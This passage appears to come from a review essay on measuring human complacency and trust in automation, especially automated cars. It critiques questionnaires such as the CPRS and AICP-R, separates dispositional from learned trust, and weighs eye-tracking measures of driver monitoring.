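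Two studies then tested whether CPRS scores predicted who would miss the most failures. Singh et al. (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, gave the tasks and the questionnaire to 24 non-pilots. Among those with high CPRS scores, the score correlated at −0.42 with the share of failures they detected. The researchers called this relationship modest, but even that may overstate it. If half the group were high scorers, a correlation among those 12 people would need a magnitude of about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

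In the second study, the researchers divided 40 participants at the median into high and low scorers. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*, reports that high scorers who worked with constantly reliable automation were significantly worse at detecting failures than the other three groups, which performed about equally well. One would expect this if the CPRS identifies people prone to complacency, since constant reliability is the condition that produces it. The group that did worse probably had only about ten people.

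The tracking results fit that explanation less well. Tracking was a manual task, and high scorers had nearly twice the tracking error of low scorers (30.15 against 15.98). If they had neglected the automated system because they trusted it, they should have had more attention to spare for tracking. Instead, they did worse at both and rated their workload higher, which looks more like a general difficulty with the tasks.

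Results from other questionnaires in the same study are consistent with this. Gawron reports that the CPRS correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The second correlation means that the CPRS shared half its variation with absent-mindedness in this sample. Prinzel suggests that people who run short of attention resort to trusting the automation. That may be true, but inattentive people could also miss failures whatever they think of automation. The study cannot separate these explanations.

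The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. Gawron describes the answers in this study as running from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, the reverse of the original scoring for favourable statements. Unless the researchers recoded the answers, their high scorers were the people who liked automation least.

A low score is not always a good sign either. In a related experiment, Prinzel had 30 people do the simulated flight tasks and let them hand the tracking over to automation. Those with more confidence in their own abilities had lower CPRS scores and generally performed better. But when the workload was high, they kept doing the tracking themselves and performed worse than the less confident participants.

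### The AICP-R and its two scales

By 2019 most researchers thought of complacency as a failure to monitor, while the CPRS remained a questionnaire about attitudes to particular machines. Some of those machines had gone out of use. Researchers also disagreed about how to score the CPRS, and many added all the items into one total even though it had four factors. The AICP-R was a response to these problems. Its lead developer had written the six-item Propensity to Trust Machines scale described earlier.

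The new questionnaire has ten statements, none of which mentions a specific technology. Several describe a person who is busy or has other tasks to do, because the developers expected that otherwise almost everyone would say they monitor often, and their answers would differ little. Laboratory research supports this choice, since Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

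The developers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money, and paid them 50 cents each. They removed 25 people for careless or highly unusual answers, which left 475 with an average age of 35. They then split the sample at random, using one half to find out how the statements grouped together and the other half to check the result. This procedure is stronger than the one used for the CPRS, where the groups and most of the evidence for them came from the same 139 students.

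The statements formed two groups of five. The first, which the developers called Alleviating Workload, includes "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" and a statement that it makes sense to delegate a task to automation when one has a lot to do. The second, which they called Monitoring, includes "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" and a statement that automation does not usually need much attention while it is running. Both scales had acceptable internal consistency, with alphas of 0.84 and 0.77.

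Scores on the two scales correlated at only 0.14, so they share about 2 per cent of their variation. Wanting help from a machine therefore barely predicts whether a person sees a need to watch it. The developers recommend treating the two as separate scales. Suppose Ruth gladly hands work to automation but believes in checking it, while her brother avoids automation but sees no point in watching it once it is on. If all ten statements were averaged, they could get the same score, although only her brother's attitude should worry a carmaker.

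Agreement with the workload statements was also high, averaging about 4 out of 5. Most people think automation should make work easier, and that view does not seem complacent. The developers suggest that this scale may be better at predicting whether people switch a system on. For Ruth, it might predict whether she uses lane keeping on the way home, while the Monitoring scale would relate more to where she looks once it is on.

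On the Monitoring scale, people mostly agreed that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance (average 4.0 before the developers reversed the scoring). They were much less sure that they would watch automation carefully for errors when they had a lot to do (average 3.25). The first statement was also the weakest item in the scale. Statements about what a person would do are probably more useful for predicting behaviour, since nearly everyone agrees that they should pay attention.

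### How the CPRS fared in the same sample

The 475 people also answered 12 of the 16 scored statements in the CPRS, which were all that the AICP-R's developers could obtain. The four missing statements appear to be the ones on general attitudes, because the 1993 article prints a full list only for the other four groups of statements.

The answers fitted the original four-factor model poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A single-factor model did little better, at 0.76. The confidence subscale had an alpha of 0.71, but the alphas for reliance, trust and safety were 0.39, 0.38 and 0.34, which are too low for these three subscales to be interpreted separately.

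An alpha of 0.34 for the two safety statements means that the answers correlated at about 0.20, whereas the 1993 figure implied a correlation of 0.90. Part of the drop may be due to the questionnaire's age. A student in 1993 probably had an opinion on video recorders and library card catalogues, while many people answering 25 years later would have had to guess. But the original figure was implausible, so the questionnaire may never have been as consistent as it seemed.

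The total score was more internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.74, and it still works as a rough measure of how favourably people view automation. The correlations below show how closely this measure is related to trust. The last column shows the correlations with how often people said they would monitor automation in imagined situations.

| Scale | Correlation with propensity to trust machines | Correlation with CPRS | Correlation with stated monitoring |
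|---|---|---|---|
| CPRS (12 statements) | 0.54 | – | −0.08 |
| Alleviating Workload | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| Propensity to trust machines | – | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| High expectations of automation | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.25 |

The CPRS and Alleviating Workload each correlate with propensity to trust about as strongly as they do with each other. Random error in the answers lowers such correlations. After correction for it, the correlation between the CPRS and propensity to trust rises to about 0.67. A researcher who gives drivers both the CPRS and a propensity questionnaire will therefore measure largely, though not entirely, the same thing with each.

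The Monitoring scale has a correlation of only 0.05 with the CPRS, so people who like cash machines and automatic landing systems are no more likely than others to think that monitoring is a waste of time. This makes the laboratory results with the CPRS harder to explain. If high scorers on the CPRS did miss more failures, it was probably not because they thought monitoring was unnecessary. Trust might have made them watch less even if they had no view on monitoring, or the absent-mindedness in the NASA study might have been responsible. With samples of 24 and 40, chance is also a plausible explanation.

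### What a high Monitoring score means

To test the new scales, the developers asked people to imagine being very busy while using automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot of a full passenger jet. For each, people said how often they would monitor the system, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). Their answers correlated at −0.38 with the Monitoring scale, which means the two share about 14 per cent of their variation. The correlation with the CPRS was −0.08, which means less than 1 per cent of the variation is shared.

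The tables show that the article's abstract mistakenly reports an unstandardised regression coefficient, −0.42, as the correlation for the Monitoring scale. Among people with the same scores on the CPRS and Alleviating Workload, each additional point on the Monitoring scale went with an answer 0.42 points lower on the five-point question about how often they would monitor. Singh et al. coincidentally reported a correlation of −0.42 in their 1993 experiment, where the other measure was the share of failures people actually detected.

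The developers also contradict themselves about what a high score on the Monitoring scale means. In one passage they write that people with high scores were less complacent, and in another that high scores went with less willingness to monitor. The wording of the questionnaire items shows that the second is correct, because agreeing that constant monitoring is a waste of time raises the score, and the developers reverse-scored the two items that favour monitoring.

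The other measure's name adds to the confusion, because the developers call it hypothetical complacency even though a high score means more monitoring. The footnote on this measure explains only why they dropped five other situations and doesn't mention reversing the scores. The remaining correlations also fit this reading. People with high expectations of automation had higher Monitoring scores (0.26) and said they would monitor less often (−0.25). Anyone who used the mistaken passage to choose drivers for extra training would pick those who already believe in watching the car.

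Unsurprisingly, people who see little need to watch automation say that they would watch it less. The CPRS, propensity to trust, the two perfect-automation scales and a scale on liking to multitask together explained about 6 per cent of the variation in these answers. Adding the two AICP-R scales raised this to 16 per cent, and nearly all of the gain came from the Monitoring scale.

This is still weak evidence about behaviour, because people answer nearly the same question twice. In the questionnaire, they rate how likely they are to watch automation carefully when busy, and minutes later they say how often they would monitor it when busy. Some correlation is therefore almost guaranteed, and it is perhaps surprising that it was not higher. The developers accept that people may behave differently when the stakes are real, and call for tests with eye tracking and actual automation failures.

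The question asked people to imagine a self-driving car but did not specify its level of automation, so the answers show how much people expect to monitor the car but not whether that would be enough.

### General statements or particular machines

The AICP-R's developers left out specific technologies so that the questionnaire would not go out of date. In *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, Kristianna Radley of the University of Utah argues that this general wording can hide differences between technologies, including between levels of automation in cars, and that the AICP-R may have moved too far from the original questionnaire.

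Radley therefore updated the CPRS instead. In one new statement, the respondent does not take a receipt when paying by card at a petrol station because the transfer is free of errors. She gave her version to 99 psychology students and asked how often they used various technologies, expecting frequent users to score higher. Two of the 24 comparisons between frequent and infrequent users were significant, both for the same technology, and chance alone would produce about one. Radley did not check whether the new statements still formed the original four groups, and she did not measure monitoring, so her version has not overcome the main weakness of the CPRS.

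Her objection to general wording is stronger than her questionnaire. The AICP-R's developers concede that nobody had tested whether complacency potential is the same across technologies, and their own data give reason to doubt that it is. They originally asked about ten imagined situations, including a robot vacuum cleaner and a spell checker. Answers about the five less dangerous situations formed a separate group, and the developers dropped those situations. So how much a person would watch a spell checker may be a poor guide to how much they would watch an autopilot.

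The AICP-R's general wording keeps it a measure of disposition, an advantage that questionnaires written for drivers lose. One such questionnaire, which 441 users of automated vehicles completed, has 16 items on how they perceive, think and act while the car is driving, how well they understand it and how much they depend on it. These items are closer to the behaviour that matters on the road, but the answers will also reflect what people have learned from using their cars.

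Anyone adapting the Monitoring scale for drivers would also have to specify the level of automation, because a Level 3 driver may be right to agree that constant monitoring is a waste of time.

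## Trust as a trait and trust learned from one system

A driver's answers to questions about her own car reflect both her general attitude toward machines and what she has learned from driving that car. To separate the two, researchers need to explain how a general tendency turns into trust in one car, and they need a study design that could show that the two differ. Several groups have proposed explanations, but few have used such a design.

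### How a tendency becomes trust in one car

Most accounts describe a loop that starts before Ruth's first drive, when her general trust in machines affects how she interprets what she hears about the car. If she expects machines to work, she may treat the late braking her colleague mentioned as a quirk, whereas a more sceptical driver might leave the system off.

During a trip, a driver's trust affects which situations she leaves to the car. She sees how the car handles them, compares that with what she expected, and revises her beliefs about how reliable, predictable and competent it is. Her trust changes with those beliefs, and she starts the next trip at the new level.

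The loop works only if she sees what the car does, and *Trust in automated vehicles* notes that other activities can hinder calibration by keeping the driver from observing the system. It also adds a belief missing from Lee and See's account, that the driver can take back control when she wants or needs to. Two drivers may think equally well of the car's steering, but only the one who is sure she can catch its mistakes lets it steer through the roadworks. Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), in a Chinese review with the same English title, divide the process into four stages: dispositional, initial, real-time and post-use trust.

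Disposition may also affect trust through feelings. In a simulator study at Ulm University, people with higher self-esteem and more confidence in their abilities felt less anxious when researchers introduced them to an automated driving system. Those who felt less anxious trusted the system more after driving with it for a while.

Some researchers have turned the loop into mathematics. One model that Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, list among several uses the beta distribution, which in its simplest form amounts to keeping a tally:

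trust = (*a* + successes) / (*a* + *b* + successes + failures).

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad experiences that a driver acts as if she has already had. Suppose Ruth starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and her brother starts with 5 and 5. Her trust begins at 0.80 and his at 0.50. After ten faultless manoeuvres they are at 0.90 and 0.75, and after ninety at 0.98 and 0.95. If people learn like this, their general tendency to trust should matter most around the first drive and then fade in importance. It would fade more slowly if sceptical drivers gave more weight to failures or were more likely to interpret normal driving as a failure.

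### Situational and learned trust overlap

*Trust in automated vehicles* criticises the three-layer model for failing to distinguish clearly between situational and learned trust, which arise from the same events. If a researcher asks Ruth at the roadworks how much she trusts the car, her answer reflects both. One researcher may report it as situational trust and another as learned trust, and readers will think the two researchers measured different things.

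The proposed replacement has two parts. Expectations cover the dispositional and initial learned trust a driver has before using the system. Calibration covers the situational and dynamic learned trust that comes from using it. This division suits a study that follows drivers through a single trip, because researchers cannot tell exactly when a passing doubt becomes a settled opinion.

It is less useful for deciding whether trust is a trait, because expectations now include both Ruth's lasting tendency to trust and the effect of an advertisement she saw last week. Researchers can measure these separately before she drives by asking about machines in general and then about this car, so the older labels are worth keeping for that purpose. They can also partly separate situational from learned trust by having the same driver rate the same car under many conditions. The part of her ratings that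 changes with the rain and the roadworks is situational, and the part that stays the same reflects her disposition and what she has learned.

### Three kinds of question

The PTT-A and similar trait scales measure trust in machines in general. Jian's scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, measures trust in one system. People usually rate its twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as being wary of the system, and seven are favourable, such as finding it reliable.

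The scale measures initial learned trust when people complete it before the first drive, and mostly dynamic learned trust after several drives. But one of its statements is that the person is familiar with the system. A driver who changes her rating of this statement from 1 to 7 raises her average by half a point, even if she trusts the car no more than before. Researchers who use the full scale to track trust over weeks of driving should check whether familiarity accounts for part of any rise in scores.

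Other researchers repeat a single question throughout the drive. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) had 70 students answer "How much do you trust the AV?" from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds during two simulated drives of about 15 minutes each. Such ratings show a dip in trust that a questionnaire at the end of the trip would miss. However, researchers cannot calculate internal consistency for a single question, and asking it some 70 times may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would.

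### How trust changes over the first drives

In two simulator experiments at Ulm University, researchers paused the simulation after each automated overtaking manoeuvre and gave drivers five or seven statements from Jian's scale. The first experiment is the one mentioned earlier, in which every driver went through a takeover.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a car with conditional automation drove them along a motorway. When the car did not malfunction, average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 on the seven-point scale over seven overtaking manoeuvres. Trust in the whole sample fell from 5.5 to 5.3 after the first takeover request and then returned to 5.5. For half the drivers, the car also malfunctioned, stopping at the roadside without explanation. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 and returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. A second takeover request near the end lowered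 trust in both groups, and it did not recover.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether warning drivers protects their trust. Some drivers learned beforehand that glare and reflections could interfere with the sensors, and tried out the emergency stop. When the car malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among drivers without this information but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those who had it. The researchers concluded that the information prevented the drop, but the evidence is fairly weak because the groups had only 11 and 12 people and the researchers tested the change within each group instead of comparing the two changes.

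These averages show how the typical driver learns, but not whether drivers keep their rank order. The spread of the scores is more relevant to traits. Just before the malfunction, the standard deviation among the drivers who were about to experience it was 0.88. If the scores were normally distributed, two of these drivers picked at random would differ by about one point on average, more than the 0.6-point drop the malfunction caused. All of them had used the same simulated car. Some may have trusted machines more in general, while others may simply have liked this car, but the experiment was not able to separate these explanations.

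Beggiato's study leaves the same question open because its 15 drivers answered Jian's scale about a single car throughout. Their trust in adaptive cruise control levelled off after the fifth of ten drives, but such a plateau may not last. In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues measured trust in two simulator experiments and found that it rose during short-term use but had dropped after four months.

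### What would tell a trait from learned trust

If general trust is a trait, people's rank order on it should stay roughly the same for years. PTT-A scores were acceptably stable over about a year. Learned trust should be easier to change, since one bad experience at roadworks can alter what a driver thinks of her car. Stability alone doesn't distinguish the two, though, because opinions about a familiar car can also become very stable.

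A trait should also carry over from one machine to another. If Ruth's disposition leads her to trust her own car more than most owners trust theirs, she should tend to trust a hire car more than most people do. Trust learned from her own car's behaviour should carry over only as far as the two cars resemble each other.

The two should also have different causes, with general trust more closely related to personality and learned trust to the car's record of mistakes. Finally, each should predict behaviour that the other does not. General trust might predict who switches on an unfamiliar system, while learned trust might predict who stops watching on the daily commute. If general trust adds nothing to the prediction once researchers know how much drivers trust their own car, it still matters as a starting point for learning, but a carmaker would do better to ask drivers how much they trust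 the car.

### Four drivers and two cars

Researchers could test whether trust carries over from one car to another. In an invented example, four drivers rate their trust in two cars from 0 to 100 on three occasions.

| Driver | Car A, 1st | Car A, 2nd | Car A, 3rd | Car B, 1st | Car B, 2nd | Car B, 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 66 | 75 | 75 | 66 | 75 | 75 |
| Ben | 72 | 81 | 81 | 48 | 57 | 57 |
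| Carla | 60 | 69 | 69 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| Dev | 42 | 51 | 51 | 42 | 51 | 51 |

The overall average is 60, and each rating is a sum:

rating = 60 + driver + car + driver-by-car + occasion.

Ruth's six ratings average 72, so her driver part is +12. The driver parts for Ben, Carla and Dev are +6, −6 and −12. Car A averages 66 and car B 54, so their car parts are +6 and −6. Ratings average 54 on the first occasion and 63 on each of the other two, so the occasion parts are −6, +3 and +3.

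The driver-by-car part is the difference between a driver's trust in one car and the trust expected from his general level and the car's general standing. Ben's expected average in car A is 60 + 6 + 6 = 72. His actual average is 78, so his driver-by-car part is +6 in car A. It is −6 in car B.

The variance from each source is the average of its squared parts.

| Source | Parts | Variance | Share |
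|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | +12, +6, −6, −12 | 90 | 50% |
| Car | +6, −6 | 36 | 20% |
| Driver-by-car | +6 or −6 | 36 | 20% |
| Occasion | −6, +3, +3 | 18 | 10% |
| Total | | 180 | 100% |

A trait would produce the driver variance, which reflects differences between drivers that hold in both cars. The car variance reflects how much higher everyone rates car A, and the driver-by-car variance reflects individual likes and dislikes. The occasion variance reflects the learning that all four drivers share. Real ratings would also contain residual variance from moods, weather and careless answers, and drivers would learn at different speeds.

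If the researchers had tested only car A, the drivers' averages would have been 72, 78, 66 and 48, with a variance of 126. This is the sum of the driver variance (90) and the driver-by-car variance (36), which can't be separated using ratings of car A alone. Ben would look like the most trusting of the four, although he is 18 points below Ruth in car B. Extra drives in car A would not help, because Ben's liking for that car could be as steady as his general trust. The Ulm experiments and Beggiato's study have this problem.

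A trait questionnaire before the first drive helps somewhat. If PTT-A scores correlate with later trust in car A, general trust probably accounts for some of the 126. But the correlation can understate that share, because a short questionnaire doesn't capture all of a person's general trust. It can also overstate the share, because people may answer both sets of statements in the same style.

Researchers need at least two cars, and the results still depend on which two they choose. The correlation between the drivers' averages in car A and car B is a stricter measure of what carries over. Here it is 0.43, so a tendency common to both cars would account for less than half of the variation among drivers in one car. The researchers would also need several occasions, because otherwise the effect of one wet evening could look like a dislike of car B. Half the drivers should start with each car,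 since experience with one affects expectations of the next. The cars must also stay the same throughout the study, but a software update can change how well a vehicle drives, as Feng (2026) notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*.

Manchon and colleagues found in 2021 that the gap between drivers with high and low initial trust persisted after they had experienced an automated car that drove either carefully or aggressively, which resembles the driver part of the example. The less trusting drivers also lost more trust in the aggressive cars, which resembles the driver-by-car part. However, initial trust may come from what people had heard about automated cars as well as from disposition.

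### Do different things predict them?

In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen made an early attempt to separate two kinds of trust, which they called dispositional and history-based. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. The students answered the same six trust items at different times, and their earlier and later answers related differently to other variables. Because the wording was identical, the difference must have come from the timing or from what the students experienced in between.

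Liang, Gao and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to automated driving in *Personality Affects Dispositional Trust and History-Based Trust in Different Ways*. They regard trust at any moment as lying on a continuum between the two kinds. In their first study, more neurotic people had lower dispositional trust. In the second, people who were more open to experience had lower history-based trust after interacting with the system. Li, Yao and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Liang's, had also found less trust among more open people, on three measures, in *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*. They found no relation between trust and any other personality trait.

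Such results would be more convincing if researchers had measured both kinds of trust in the same people. A correlation of 0.25 among 100 people is statistically significant and one of 0.15 is not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To show that neuroticism matters more for dispositional than for history-based trust, researchers have to compare the two correlations directly.

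Psychologists at Ulm University built a fuller model that predicts learned trust in an automated driving system from three levels of personality. The lowest level contains the broad traits of extraversion, neuroticism and self-esteem. The middle level contains affinity for technology and trust in other people, and the highest contains propensity to trust automation and the acceptability of automated driving before use. They refined the model in one sample and confirmed it in a second, so it is better supported than findings from a single sample. In both samples, it fitted the data well and explained a large proportion of the variance in trust.

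Disposition does not account for all of that explained variance, because one of the two predictors closest to trust is an attitude to automated driving itself. Finding automated driving acceptable is already an opinion about such cars, which is close to initial learned trust. Researchers would need to test how well the model predicts trust without that attitude to find out how much general tendencies contribute.

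*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) gives a smaller estimate of the influence of personal characteristics. In 16 correlational studies, human-related factors had an average correlation of 0.16 with trust, compared with 0.41 for factors related to the automation. Squaring these correlations gives about 3 and 17 per cent of the variation in trust. Not all the human-related factors were lasting traits, so 0.16 is not an estimate for general trust alone. In experiments, both groups of factors had effects of about half a standard deviation.

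### Trust and behaviour in 30 young men

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, looked for links between traits, initial trust and behaviour. Their participants were 30 men, aged about 20 on average, who had never used driver assistance. Before driving, they completed a personality questionnaire, Rotter's questionnaire on trust in people and Jian's scale. They then had to brake for hazards on a desktop simulator with full automation, by hand and with partial automation, always in that order.

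Initial trust was almost unrelated to how the men's behaviour changed between full and partial automation. Its correlations with the changes were −0.10 for how well they distinguished real hazards from harmless events, −0.03 for how long they looked at the instruments, and 0.01 for reaction time. Tang and colleagues conclude that drivers' behaviour in a situation is largely independent of the trust they report beforehand.

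The sample was too small to support that conclusion firmly. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 30 people would fail to detect it nearly two times in three. Subtracting one condition from the other also removes the effect of a lasting tendency, because a driver who watches too little under both kinds of automation shows no change. These figures could show whether trusting drivers adapt differently to the level of automation, but not whether they generally watch less.

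Oddly, men who scored higher on Rotter's questionnaire about trust in people trusted the automation less (−0.42), whereas PTT-H and PTT-A scores were positively correlated (0.45) in a far larger sample. More neurotic men also scored higher on Rotter's questionnaire (0.39). Tang and colleagues suggest that neurotic people project their social wariness onto machines, but this explanation fits only if a high score on the questionnaire means wariness.

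A scoring error could explain the pattern, because Rotter's questionnaire mixes trusting and distrustful statements, and a reversed key would flip every correlation. It might also be chance in a small sample. The study's most striking claim, that men with more trust in people are prone to "social complacency", rests on a correlation of 0.39 between their scores and how much slower they braked with partial automation than by hand. If the scores were reversed, the less trusting men would be the ones with the larger difference. The correlation also came from an exploratory analysis, and the corresponding rank correlation, 0.34, was not significant.

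### Can a trait be learned?

One objection to the distinction is that people answer trait questionnaires from experience. On this view, a driver who agrees that automated systems generally work well is thinking of her satnav, her washing machine and perhaps the car she drove last year. The PTT-A would then measure learned trust averaged over many machines, and the supposed trait would only summarise a person's history.

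The tendency to trust machines is probably learned in large part. The psychologists who developed the PTT-A propose that it develops through experience with technology, and the account behind the CPRS also gives experience a role. But a learned tendency can still last, just as most adults keep for decades the accents they learned from others. By definition, dispositional trust only has to exist before contact with the system in question, so it can come from experience with other machines.

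A general trust score is dispositional enough for practical purposes, wherever it came from, if a few weeks with one car hardly change it. Researchers could test this by giving drivers the PTT-A and Jian's scale before they get a new car and again after two months. If trust in the car rose by a full point and general trust hardly moved, the general score would meet this standard. If both rose together, the trait scale would largely be measuring trust in the new car. The year-long retest of the PTT-A is encouraging, but the researchers did not give participants a new machine to use between the tests.

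The objection also becomes stronger as automated cars become common. Someone who spends two hours a day in one may take "automated systems" to mean mainly the car. Her answers to a general questionnaire would then reflect much of what she had learned from the car, and researchers would have to ask which machines she had in mind.

### Attitudes people cannot report

Questionnaires also depend on people knowing their own attitudes. In the study that used the six-item Propensity to Trust Machines scale, Merritt and colleagues also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when words about automation share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, researchers assume that the person has a favourable implicit attitude, meaning one that works without conscious thought. The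 participants then screened luggage images with an automated aid.

Scores on the implicit attitude test did not correlate significantly with scores on the propensity questionnaire. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, people with more favourable implicit attitudes or higher propensity scores trusted it more. Each measure therefore captured something that the other did not. Merritt and colleagues conclude that people may not be able to report accurately why they trust a system.

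This would help explain why a questionnaire predicts trust imperfectly even if trust has a large lasting component. An attitude that Ruth can't report might also affect her in ambiguous cases, such as roadworks with crossed lane markings. But the result comes from one session of luggage screening, so it may not apply to driving and doesn't show that the attitude lasts. Implicit tests usually have lower retest reliability than good questionnaires, so researchers would have to repeat the test over months before treating the attitude as a trait. Tang and colleagues recommend adding such tests to future driving studies.

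### Sorting people by how their trust changes

Drivers may also differ in how their trust changes with experience. Two people can have the same average trust over a trip even if one person's trust rises steadily and the other's goes up and down. Several research groups have therefore used computers to sort people by these patterns, hoping that each pattern belongs to a recognisable kind of person.

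Avetisyan and colleagues did this with their 70 students, who faced eight takeover situations in a simulator with conditional automation. In one version the car's requests were all justified, in another four of the eight were false alarms, and in a third the car missed four of the eight hazards. The program sorted the students into three groups. Trust mostly rose during the drives among the 31 "believers", rose and fell with the latest event among the 23 "oscillators", and stayed low or fell among the 16 "disbelievers".

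On a scale from 0 to 1, oscillators had the highest general trust, at 0.67 against 0.53 for believers. During the drives, believers trusted the car more, at 0.69 against 0.61 for oscillators. The researchers gave the sorting program general trust, personality and the version of the car along with the trust ratings. The groups therefore differ in general trust partly because the program used it to form them, so the reversal does not prove that general and learned trust can differ. For the same reason, it means little that a second model could assign people to the right group 89 per cent of the time.

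They also report that the groups differed in agreeableness (*F* = 2.452, *p* = 0.033). With 70 people in three groups, that *F* corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.09, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Chung and Yang avoided the circularity by grouping participants by their trust ratings alone. The 130 participants kept a drifting circle on target while looking for people in drone photographs. An automated detector, right 62 to 70 per cent of the time, advised them whether anyone was there. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The groups again included oscillators and disbelievers, along with "Bayesian decision makers", who revise their trust roughly in line with the tally described earlier.

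Participants had completed a survey of 28 personal characteristics beforehand. The three types differed in seven, whereas one or two would be expected by chance. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less benefit from automation, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted and cheerful. These differences are better evidence that lasting characteristics influence how people learn to trust, although the task was not driving.

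Chung and Yang could use the seven characteristics to predict a person's type correctly 70 per cent of the time. Simple guessing can also be fairly accurate, since calling everyone in Avetisyan's sample a believer would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Chung and Yang also chose the seven characteristics because those characteristics differed among the same 130 people, which makes the prediction look more accurate than it would in a new sample.

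Sorting programs of this kind divide people into groups even when people vary smoothly, and the researcher chooses the number of groups. Chung and Yang describe two other studies that each found two types, "followers" and "preservers" in one and "confident" and "skeptical" people in the other. To show that a type is a trait, researchers would have to find the same people in the same group months later and with a different machine. Avetisyan's and Chung's participants each used one system in one experiment, so an oscillator may be someone whose trust swings with every machine or someone who was unsure about this one.

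## Trust ratings and where drivers look

Most eye-tracking experiments have found that people who trust an automated car more look at the road less. However, most measured trust in the car participants had just used, and some tested conditional automation, in which the driver is allowed to look away. These results don't show whether a questionnaire on general trust could identify the Level 2 drivers who will stop watching the road.

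### From eye movements to a measure of monitoring

An eye tracker, either a set of cameras in the car or a pair of glasses, records where the driver is looking, often 50 times a second or more. Researchers count a fixation when the gaze rests on one spot for long enough. They divide the driver's view into areas, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the speedometer, and add up the fixations in each.

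In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), a glance is any fixation of 120 milliseconds or longer. The researchers calculated two measures from the glances. The monitoring ratio is the share of time a driver spends looking at the road, and the monitoring frequency is the rate at which the gaze switches between the road and everything else. Other researchers also report how long each glance lasts. The three are related:

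share of time on the road = glances at the road per minute × average seconds per glance ÷ 60.

They can still rank drivers differently. For example, Ruth and her brother might each play a game on the car's screen for one minute while the car drives.

| | Ruth | Her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road | 12 | 3 |
| Average length of a glance at the road | 1 s | 8 s |
| Share of time on the road | 20% | 40% |
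| Average time away between glances | 4 s | 12 s |

Ruth looks at the road four times as often as her brother, but he spends twice as much time looking at it. If a lorry ahead brakes, he may not look up for 12 seconds. Only he would set off the five-second warning in Regulation 171. A researcher who reported only the share of time spent looking at the road would call him the better supervisor, which seems wrong.

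The choice of measure also affected the results of the 2019 experiment, which compared a control condition with two conditions meant to improve drivers' situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening around the car. Average trust was 27.8 in the control condition and 30.6 and 31.3 in the other two. The monitoring ratio differed significantly among the three conditions, but the monitoring frequency did not.

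Frequency has a further drawback when researchers measure it by counting gaze switches. A driver who never looks away from the road makes no switches, and neither does one who never looks up from a phone. A low frequency therefore shows poor monitoring only if the driver is mostly looking at something other than the road.

Researchers also have to decide which areas count as monitoring. Mirrors clearly count, since a good driver checks them. The instrument panel is harder to classify, because it shows whether the automation is on but not whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road. In a simulator study of Level 2 driving at the Technical University of Munich, researchers counted the panel as away from the road when calculating how long drivers looked away, but they also treated looking at the panel more as a sign of better monitoring. Each choice is defensible, but a driver who looked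 at the panel more would seem worse on one measure and better on the other.

### Why a second task matters

Drivers with nothing else to do mostly watch the road, whether or not they trust the car. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), drivers in a real car kept their eyes on the road when they had no other task. If everyone watches the road nearly all the time, gaze varies too little between drivers for a study to reliably detect a link with trust, even if trusting drivers would look away more with a phone in their hands. Most researchers therefore give drivers a second task.

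The second task also affects where drivers look. A driver may look at a screen because the film is good, because the task is hard, or because the experimenter asked for high scores. In the field test, drivers seemed immersed in their tasks, especially when writing, which the researchers took as a sign of trust in the automation. But the drivers reported less trust in the lane keeping as the tasks became more complicated. Drivers have to look at what they are writing, so they can seem absorbed in it while feeling uneasy about the car.

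The experimenter's instructions also affect where drivers look. Drivers who choose when to pick up the phone show something about their own priorities, but if they are told to keep working on a task, their gaze partly reflects how obedient they are.

### Trust in the car during the drive

In a 2016 simulator experiment, 35 people worked on a visually demanding task during "highly automated" driving. That term usually meant roughly Level 3, so looking away was not necessarily a lapse. The researchers used drivers' gaze to measure how often they checked the automation and, unusually, compared this with all three layers of self-reported trust (dispositional, situational and learned).

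Overall, people who reported more trust checked less often while they were busy with the task. Trust also rose during the session, and people checked less often as it rose.

A lasting disposition can't explain why the same person checks less at the end of a session than at the start, but trust learned from watching the car drive well can.

Practice is another explanation, because people who are used to the simulator, the displays and the second task may need fewer glances to get the same information. In a study of people learning to use Level 2 and Level 3 displays, gaze kept changing up to the fifth contact with the system. Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by testing whether the drivers whose trust rose most also cut their checks most. If trust merely rose with practice for everybody, how much a driver's trust rose would be unrelated to how much that driver's checking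 fell.

Where drivers look may also affect their trust, since drivers who look away miss evidence that would correct it. Ruth's habit of looking at her phone on her commute could keep her opinion of the car too high.

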